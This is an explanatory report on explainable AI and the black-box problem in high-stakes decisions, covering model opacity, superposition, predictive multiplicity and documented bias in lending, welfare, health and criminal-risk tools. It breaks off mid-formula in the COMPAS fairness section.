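# Explainable AI and the black-box problem in high-stakes decisions

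## What explainable AI is and the problem it answers

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to explain the outputs of AI systems in terms people can follow. Most of these systems learn from data. Banks use them to help decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to flag illness, and welfare offices to select claims to check. Such decisions are called high-stakes because they have serious effects on a person's money, work, health, liberty or rights. Someone who loses out will want to know why, and so may the official who has to sign the decision letter. In an ordinary computer program, a programmer wrote the rule and somebody can in principle look it up, but a system that has learned from data may have no written rule to find.

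### A lender with two questions

Suppose a lender asks every applicant two yes/no questions: do you have a steady income, and do you have a long credit history? Each answer is a feature, which is one fact about a case that a model takes as input. The model is a function, fitted to data, that turns the features into an output. Here the output is a score that estimates the chance, in per cent, that the applicant will repay. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the model is

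score = 20 + 30 × (steady income) + 10 × (long history) + 20 × (both)

and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Only four kinds of applicant are possible, so the whole model fits in a small table.

| Steady income | Long credit history | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 20 | refuse |
| no | yes | 30 | refuse |
| yes | no | 50 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 80 | approve |

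The numbers 20, 30, 10 and 20 in the formula are the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the model that training sets and that affect its outputs. Nobody at the lender chose them. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of past cases, in this example old loans. Of the earlier borrowers with neither a steady income nor a long history, 20 in 100 repaid, so the first parameter is 20. Of those with a steady income but no long history, 50 in 100 repaid, which is 30 more, so the second parameter is 30. These figures are invented, and real repayment rates are much higher. Larger models also fit their parameters to data, but they do it by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections. ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, define machine learning as optimising a model's parameters so that its behaviour reflects the data.

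Even a model this small is hard to summarize in one line. A long credit history adds 10 points for an applicant without a steady income and 30 points for an applicant with one. "About 20 points" is a fair average, but it is wrong for every applicant.

A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, whether because it is secret or because it is complex. The lender's two-question model is easy to read, but it is a black box if the lender keeps it secret. ISO/IEC use "closed box" for a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs and "opaque box" for a system that is not readable in itself, but list "black box" as a synonym for each. Opacity, the property that makes a model a black box, is relative to a person. The two-question model is opaque to an applicant who never sees the formula but plain to the employee who has it on a screen.

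Secrecy gives little protection to a model this small, because an outsider who could submit one applicant of each kind would have the whole table after four tries. With 30 yes/no features instead of two, there would be 2<sup>30</sup> kinds of applicant, a little over a billion, which is too many for anyone to read even if the lender published the table. Publishing the model's parameters would not help much either if there were millions of them.

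### What counts as an explanation

A lender refuses an applicant who has a steady income but a short credit history and scores 50. The lender could write, "You needed 60 points. With a long credit history you would have had 80." This is a local explanation because it explains one output, and a counterfactual explanation because it gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. Another common kind of local explanation, feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its share in the output. An approved applicant with both a steady income and a long credit history scores 80, but 20 of those points come from having the two together, so the method needs a rule for dividing them between the features.

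A global explanation describes the whole model. For the lender, the table is one.

Readers can easily mistake a local explanation for a global one, and this can do harm. The letter to the refused applicant is true. But suppose she shows it to a friend who has neither a steady income nor a long credit history, and he concludes that a long credit history gets people loans. A long history would raise his score from 20 points to 30, and the lender would still refuse him. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes simplified local accounts of complex models as accurate only for one "slice" of the model. A reader who sees only one such account can't tell which other cases it covers.

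Explanations also differ in whether they are built into the model or added later. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that people cannot read directly. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, like the lender's formula. Lipton drew this distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), separating transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. He added that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques try to work out what particular parameters do.

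A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can misdescribe what the model computes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches that computation. If the lender had told the refused applicant that her income was the problem, the explanation would have been clear and short but unfaithful. With a readable model, she could have checked the explanation against the model itself.

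### Explainability and interpretability

Experts have not agreed on the difference between explainability and interpretability. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some researchers still separate the terms while others use them interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language software, and 7 of them treated the terms as synonyms. When asked for definitions, 10 of the 15 took explainability to mean accounting for a model's output regardless of its internal workings, and 10 took interpretability to mean understanding those workings.

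The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used "explainability" and "interpretability" nearly the other way round. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST, 2021) argued that they are distinct requirements. It defined explainability as the ability to describe the process that leads to an output, which is mostly useful to developers, and interpretability as the ability to put the output in context for the people who use or regulate the system. Two years later, the *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* section of NIST's risk framework (2023) listed "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of a trustworthy system.

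None of these definitions is wrong. This report follows ISO/IEC in using "explainability" as the umbrella term for whatever allows a given audience to grasp the reasons for a system's behaviour. The audience matters because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a loan applicant. The report uses "interpretable" only in the phrase "inherently interpretable model".

### From hand-written rules to trained networks

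People wanted computer programs to explain their reasoning before today's machine-learning models existed. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infectious diseases. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that its builders had obtained from human experts and entered by hand. Early on, the builders wanted MYCIN to explain its reasoning and defend its advice, but they worked out only gradually what that involved. The team recalled in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, people remarked that the same rule in English would tell a physician why the program had asked a question.

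*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session from the finished system. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The reply lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then gives rule 37, which states that if such an organism was not caught in hospital, it very probably belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of gut bacteria. The rule has a weight of 0.8, which represents the strength of the evidence. Typing WHY again brings up the larger goal that rule 37 serves. The physician can also type HOW to see the grounds for any one fact. The program answers "You said so" when asked how it knows that the organism is gram-negative.

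These explanations were faithful almost by construction, since the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that the program ran, but faithfulness alone did not make them useful. MYCIN could recite rule 37 but could not explain why the rule was good medicine, because it held no such information. This was a serious gap, especially for students. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, recounts that physicians would ignore an expert system's advice if it came without a rationale, and that replaying the system's rules was not an adequate rationale. By 1988, two researchers, Swartout and Moore, had named this mistake the "recap as explanation" myth.

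Expert systems lost favour in the 1990s. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes this to the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into rules, since experts have never put much of it into words. Neural networks avoid this difficulty because no expert has to state a rule. They consist of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, and training sets the parameters on the connections. Early on, however, Baron described networks in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* as black boxes whose decisions nobody could explain, and Andrews et al. (1995) warned in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining them.

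Researchers in the 1990s tried to extract rules from trained neural networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that relies only on querying the network. It generates cases, records how the network classifies each one, and builds a decision tree, a chart of branching questions, that matches the network's answers as closely as possible. They limited the tree to 15 questions to keep it readable. On the records of 303 heart patients, the tree and the network gave the same answer 94.1% of the time. Across four tasks, agreement ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

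These are good results, and the tree was also more accurate than one grown directly from the patient data (81.8% against 71.0%), while the network itself reached 84.5%. But the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the 303 patients, so for about 18 of them it explains a decision the network did not make, and nothing in the tree shows which patients they are. Most of the later argument about post-hoc explanation concerns this kind of mismatch.

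The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy*, but it caught on only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, took it up. By then the most successful models were neural networks with many layers, known as deep learning, and they were far larger than any Craven and Shavlik had queried. DARPA planned its program in 2015, and the research ran for four years from 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) described the program to prospective bidders in August 2016. Gunning's slides from the following year, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), list questions a user would want to ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

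DARPA's explainable AI programme paid 11 teams to develop explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that an explainable system should give its rationale, make its strengths and weaknesses clear, and give the user some idea of how it will behave in future. They assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, and illustrated this with a graph they labelled notional. They also held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation works. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports lessons from one team's experiments, including that people form "fantastically wrong" pictures of how an AI system works and are slow to give them up.

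Besides defence funding, growing public concern during the 2010s about racial and other bias in software that informed criminal sentences and credit ratings probably added to the demand for explanations, though it is hard to say by how much. Legislators also took an interest, and some people now have a legal right to an explanation. The field had begun with physicians asking a program about bacteria, but it gained a second audience in the people affected by a system's decisions, who had not chosen to use it.

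Of the 15 practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, 11 said that the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes. The group was small and came from one part of the field, and their complaints ranged from slow software to unclear regulations. Three questions underlie these complaints, and better software alone may not settle them. Why are trained models opaque, even to the people who build them? What bias and error can go unnoticed in a model that nobody can interpret? Can an explanation be short enough for a person to follow and still accurately describe what the model computes?

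## Why models that tune their own parameters are hard to explain

Each of the four parameters in the lender's formula had a plain meaning because it came straight from the repayment rates of earlier borrowers. Parameters in larger models rarely have a meaning that anyone can state. This is partly because of how training sets them, as an example with two applicants can show.

### Training two weights by hand

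Take a model with no constant and no bonus for having both features:

score = w<sub>1</sub> × income + w<sub>2</sub> × history

Income and history are again 1 for yes and 0 for no. The target is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. The parameters w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are weights (numbers that multiply an input), and both start at 0.

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. A common choice is half the squared gap between target and score:

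error = ½ × (target − score)²

Gradient descent moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the error. The slope of the error with respect to w<sub>1</sub> is −(target − score) × income. (The ½ is there only to cancel the 2 that comes from squaring.) So the rule for each weight is

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (target − score) × feature

The 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. A person picks it.

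| Applicant (income, history) | Outcome | Target | Score before the step | Gap | Weights after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | repaid | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| (1, 0) | defaulted | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | (0.09, 0.1) |

The first applicant's gap of 1 raises both weights by 0.1. The second applicant scores 0.1 and defaults, so the income weight falls by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. The history weight does not change because this applicant's history feature is 0.

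The only reason a steady income now adds 0.09 to a score and a long history adds 0.1 is that one borrower repaid when the score was 0 and another defaulted when it was 0.1. Nobody judged that income should count for slightly less. The same two borrowers and the same rule would produce a different model in the opposite order. If the defaulter comes first, the score and the target are both 0, so the weights don't change, and the other borrower's repayment then raises both to 0.1.

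With thousands of loans and a model this simple, the order matters much less, and the weights end up close to the values that fit the data best. They still result from correcting past errors, but those are not always the errors the lender cares about. A lender wants few misjudged loans, but a count of misjudged loans has no slope for gradient descent to follow. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) explains that many algorithms therefore reduce a smooth substitute for that count.

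### From two weights to a million

The two-weight model adds the same number of points for a long history for every applicant, but in the lender's table a long history adds more points if the applicant also has a steady income. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A model that only adds up a separate contribution from each feature cannot represent an interaction. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the best such model for the lender's table is 15 + 40 × income + 20 × history, which is off by 5 points for every kind.

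Rudin and Carlson give a medical example of an additive model, a stroke-risk score in which no term involves more than one feature. A doctor can add it up on paper. If terms can combine features, a model with thirty features could use any of 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and nobody can say beforehand which will matter.

Neural networks do not need anyone to say. A typical unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Consider the unit

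max(0, income + history − 1)

The unit outputs 1 for an applicant with both features and 0 for everyone else. Adding 20 times its output to 20 + 30 × income + 10 × history reproduces the lender's table exactly.

That unit is readable because a person designed it as an example. In a real network the weights start at random values, because if they all started equal, every unit in a layer would receive the same corrections and stay identical. Training then adjusts each unit's weights to lower the error on past cases, whether or not the unit comes to represent anything. The units in the next layer take the first layer's outputs as inputs, so they combine values that are already combinations of features. A network with 30 features, two layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,031,000 weights, and all but 30,000 of them multiply the outputs of other units, which have no names.

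### Concepts without a unit of their own

Explaining such a network would be much easier if each unit stood for one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" are both concepts, but a concept in a network need not have a natural description in human language. Papers in this area often call concepts "features", which is confusing because a loan model's features are its inputs.

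A network can spread a concept over many units, which has been called distributed representation since the 1980s. Barez and colleagues credit Hinton with showing in 1986 that networks can learn such representations. Suppose a steady income adds (1, 1) to the values of two units, and a long history adds (1, −1). An applicant with both has (2, 0). Neither unit represents income alone, but both facts can be recovered, because half the sum of the two values gives income and half the difference gives history. Someone who looked only at the first unit would see it respond to both facts and might conclude that it was muddled.

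Researchers usually call a network's units neurons, and they call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most neurons in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are polysemantic, though the same layer can also contain neurons that respond to a single concept.

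One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, meaning independent numbers to hold them in. This sounds impossible, and a small example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows how it can work. Store three colours in two numbers, as three directions spread evenly around a circle:

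- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−½, √3/2)
- blue = (−½, −√3/2)

The test for a colour multiplies the stored pair by that colour's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only green is present, the test for green gives 1 and the tests for red and blue give −½. The −½ is interference, caused by the overlap between directions, and a unit that replaces negative numbers with 0 removes it. With red and green both fully present, the tests for red, green and blue give ½, ½ and −1, so the pair still shows which two are there. But if all three are fully present, the pair is (0, 0), the same as for no colour at all. Weaker mixtures can also share a pair. A dark red with only a third of full red has the same pair as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue.

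So the code works only if few concepts are present at once. Most concepts meet this condition, since a given sentence is about very few of the things that sentences can be about. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that in a layer of d units with well-spread directions, a simple readout can identify any combination of up to roughly √d concepts, even though the layer stores more than d. For random combinations, they prove a much higher limit, close to d apart from a logarithmic factor.

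Networks do learn such codes in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Training produced this arrangement, which no one had specified, because it lowered the error.

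How much of this happens in large models is less certain. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can become polysemantic even in networks that have enough units for every concept. For example, two concepts stored as (1, 1) and (1, −1) share two units, although each could have had its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by whether the directions overlap and the concepts can still be read back, not by what single neurons respond to. The usual measures also count neurons that respond to both senses of words like "bank" as superposition, but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most of these neurons track the word's form regardless of its meaning, and only a small remainder are shared between concepts.

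Nearly all this evidence concerns language and image models. A credit-scoring network with 30 inputs may rely less on superposition, though it could still spread a concept over many units. Whatever the cause, if a reason that a person would recognise is a pattern across hundreds of units, and each of those units also takes part in other patterns, reading the units one by one will not reveal it.

### Three kinds of opacity and three kinds of transparency

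A model is opaque to a person if that person cannot follow the route from an input to the output with the access, training and time they have. Too little of any one of these can make the model opaque.

Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is the observer's lack of technical training. The third comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful, and access and training are not enough to overcome it. Publication removes the first, and teaching or a plain-language account may remove the second, but neither does much about the third. The forms can also occur together. A bank may keep secret a network that its own staff could not explain, and a court order to publish it would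 remove only the secrecy.

Transparency comes in several senses too. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates three, which researchers still use:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to know what it will arrive at. For linear models they can prove that training converges to a single solution.

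Three awkward cases show how the two lists fit together.

| Model | Source of opacity | Can a person simulate it? | Can a person read its parts? | Do people understand the training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secret two-line formula | secrecy | yes, once published | mostly, once published | yes, for standard methods |
| A published model with a billion weights | scale | no | not weight by weight | they know the steps but not what the steps will produce |
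| A decision tree with 10,000 branches | scale, for the tree as a whole | one decision, yes; the whole tree, no | yes, question by question | yes, split by split |

Explaining a secret formula takes no new research, because its owner can publish it. But readers can still misinterpret the weights in a short formula. Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who took the weight for the effect of the vaccine could get the direction of that effect wrong.

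Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to get through a billion weights once, so no one will follow such a model by reading it. Publishing it is still useful because outsiders can test it on their own cases. Whether it counts as algorithmically transparent depends on the definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says it takes its three senses of transparency from Lipton and others, but it defines this one as a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. A published network meets that definition but not Lipton's, since he wrote in 2016 that no one could guarantee in advance that deep-learning methods would work on a new problem.

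The tree's individual decisions are easier to explain than the tree as a whole. If the 10,000 branches are end points and the tree is reasonably balanced, a single applicant passes through about 14 yes/no questions, since 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384. Anyone can check those in a few minutes, so every applicant can get a short and faithful local explanation. But a regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people in general would have to read 10,000 such paths. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the length of one computation, and concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable. A compact neural network can be easier to follow than a huge tree. In practice, researchers limit the depth of a tree to keep it readable, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does.

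### The objection that every weight can be inspected

Some people think talk of black boxes is overblown because nothing in a network is hidden from its owner. A network is a file of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. The owner can look at every weight, change any of them and run the same case again, in principle with exactly repeatable results.

As a point about access this is right. Barez and colleagues make it themselves when they compare networks with brains, whose internal states are far harder to observe or alter. The trouble is that a weight has no fixed meaning apart from the other weights. The lender's table shows this in miniature. Here are two networks, each with one unit:

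score = 20 + 30 × income + 10 × history + 20 × max(0, income + history − 1)

score = 50 × income + 30 × history + 20 × max(0, 1 − income − history)

The unit in the first network picks out applicants with both features, and the unit in the second picks out applicants with neither. Both networks give 20, 30, 50 and 80 for the four kinds of applicant, so no applicant could tell which one the lender was using. But an auditor inspecting the weights would find a 30 next to income in one network and a 50 in the other. Neither number is an error, but neither measures the importance of income. Doubling every number inside the brackets of max and halving the 20 in front of it would also change the weights without changing any score.

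The auditor can work all this out for one unit and see that the two networks are the same function, but she can't do this for a million weights, and inspecting them one at a time doesn't answer her questions. She wants to know, for example, whether the model treats gaps in employment as a sign of unreliability. If the network represents that at all, it does so as a pattern across units, which she would have to find before she could inspect it. Shi and colleagues stress that the concepts in a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers must estimate them from its weights or activity. Tools for this exist, especially for language models, and have had partial success.

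The objection does show that opacity from scale is a practical limit rather than a fundamental one. Better tools could reduce it because the parameters themselves are available to inspect.

### Many models for the same data

Even if a lender could explain exactly how its model reached each score, a refused applicant could still ask why the lender used that model and not another. Often there is no good answer, because many models fit the data about equally well. Rudin and Carlson ran several standard methods on one small data set and found that many of them predicted about equally well, though the fitted curves looked quite different. Changing one setting in a neural network produced a completely different curve.

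Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases in which competing models disagree about what to predict for the same people. "Competing" has a precise sense here. Start from a baseline model, normally the most accurate one, and choose a tolerance ε. A competing model is any model of the same type whose error rate is at most the baseline's plus ε. Two numbers then measure how bad the conflict is:

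- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender swapped the baseline for a single competing model.

Their example is small enough to check by hand. There are 100 people described by two yes/no features, with 25 people for each combination. Everyone with exactly one of the features has a good outcome, and everyone else has a bad one. A model that adds up weights and applies a cut-off can get at most three of the four groups right.

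| Features | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | bad | bad | bad | bad | good |
| (0, 1) | good | good | good | bad | good |
| (1, 0) | good | good | bad | good | good |
| (1, 1) | bad | good | bad | bad | bad |

All four models are right about 75 people, and no additive model does better. Yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because whichever model the lender picks, every person would get the opposite prediction from at least one of the others.

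When two models disagree on a yes/no prediction, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues state the bound as discrepancy ≤ 2 × (baseline error rate) + ε, so a more accurate baseline lowers it. In the example, the bound is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, so the four models disagree as much as possible.

The example is contrived, and a model with one interaction term would get all 100 people right. Such a perfect model is rarely available for real data. On records from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a competing model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These were all linear models, which people usually consider readable, so readable models can have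 this problem too.

Counting flipped yes/no answers can understate how much two models disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes/no prediction for everyone but put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. If a lender set interest rates by estimated risk, that person would presumably pay very different rates under the two models.

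In practice, the choice of model may depend on a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy on one test, a developer's habit, or the random numbers from which training began. Even in the hand-worked example, the final weights depended on which of the two borrowers came first. An explanation can be entirely faithful to the chosen model and still leave all of this out. "You were refused because your history is short" may correctly describe the computation even though another, equally accurate model would have approved the same person.

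Multiplicity undercuts the claim that the data left the lender no choice, but it does not show that any particular refusal was wrong. Two loan officers also disagree, and a lender has to use some rule. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result, and that an organisation may want to ignore the model's predictions for them. The lender would first have to measure the ambiguity, since neither the model's accuracy nor an explanation of a single decision reveals it.

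## How bias and error enter a trained model and go unnoticed

Equally accurate models can produce different results for whole groups of people as well as for individuals, and a lender that compares models only by accuracy will not notice. Some of these differences are biases, meaning that they systematically disadvantage a group in a way that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Bias and other errors enter a model in at least four ways: direct use of a protected trait (one covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex or disability), proxies for such a trait, labels that measure the wrong thing, and shortcuts that work on the training data but fail elsewhere.

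### Protected traits and proxies

Anyone who has a model's list of features can easily spot direct use of a trait such as gender or nationality. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a "Fraud Scorecard" that Amsterdam, Leiden and other Dutch cities once applied to welfare applicants. Its risk factors included gender and parenthood. O'Sullivan's *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026) reports that the national system for detecting childcare benefits fraud penalised dual nationality. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

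A model that ignores a trait such as sex can still be unfair. COMPAS is a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants it rated high-risk in Broward County, Florida, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women did, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A judge who read the rating the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. The developer offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

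A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, and it can bring a trait back after the lender has deleted it. Suppose 80% of the applicants in group B live in postcode N, and 20% of those in group A. The model takes postcode as a feature but not group. It refuses 50% of applicants from N, whichever group they belong to, and 10% of applicants from anywhere else. The refusal rates are

- group A: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%
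- group B: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

With 800 applicants in A and 200 in B, the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live in N | 160, of whom 80 refused | 160, of whom 80 refused |
| Live elsewhere | 640, of whom 64 refused | 40, of whom 4 refused |
| All applicants | 800, of whom 144 refused (18%) | 200, of whom 84 refused (42%) |

Two neighbours in N have the same chance of refusal, so comparing them would not reveal the bias, and neither would the model's average accuracy. Suppose the model is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, and all 100 mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. If 80 of the mistakes fall on A and 20 on B, the error rate is 10% in each group. If 40 fall on A and 60 on B, the rates are 5% and 30%. Accuracy is 90% in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the mistakes are divided between the groups. A real lender has even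 less information, since it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The gap between 18% and 42% does not prove that any refusal was a mistake. If people in N do default more often, the model may be accurate and still have a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group more than another. Whether the law allows this depends on the lender's justification.

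Proxies can be less obvious than a postcode. In Rotterdam, a welfare model ranked recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used a risk profile to decide which students to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that searches for clusters of similar students whom the profile treated unequally, without needing data on ethnicity. Vocational education and living close to one's parents stood out. Figures from the national statistics office linked both to a non-European migration background, a connection that a list of the profile's features would not have shown.

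### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. Often nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers choose a stand-in. If the stand-in is biased, the model has what *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls label bias.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented a large case of racial bias in a commercial model that many American health systems were using to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. The model did not take race as a feature. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital and linked them to medical records and insurance claims. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the extra-care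 programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The cause was the label the developer had trained the model to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to reaching a doctor and lower trust in the health system. At the median score, the two groups went on to have similar costs, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so checking the model only against cost would not have revealed the bias.

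To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model could have predicted perfectly. The researchers also trained new models on different labels, which gives a better idea of what a developer could have achieved. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

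Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but this did little to correct the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients by score alone.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. They needed to know what the developer had trained the model to predict to trace the gap to the label, and outsiders seldom have that information.

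Labels can also miss people altogether. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's national model, which scored children for the risk that their rights were being violated. The model had given a score of not at risk to about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. But separation was a poor measure of harm. Many children suffered severe violations and never entered a separation programme because it had no room, a judge decided otherwise or the agency never heard of them.

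### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained two years of scores through a public-records request and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. It treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a higher-risk rating.

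Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. A check of overall accuracy would have largely missed this disparity, because ProPublica's counts imply that the ratings were right for 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants.

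The developer, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It defended COMPAS on the standard of predictive parity, which requires a higher-risk rating to be equally reliable in each group. COMPAS came close to meeting that standard. By ProPublica's count, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating went on to reoffend.

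Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that a tool cannot in general have both predictive parity and equal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. If more people reoffend in one group, the tool will wrongly flag a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders.

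| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 24 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 16 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 27% |

If 60% of the flags in each group are correct, group 1 has 30 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, while group 2 has 24 correct flags and 16 wrong ones. Group 1 also has fewer people who will not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

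In general, let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

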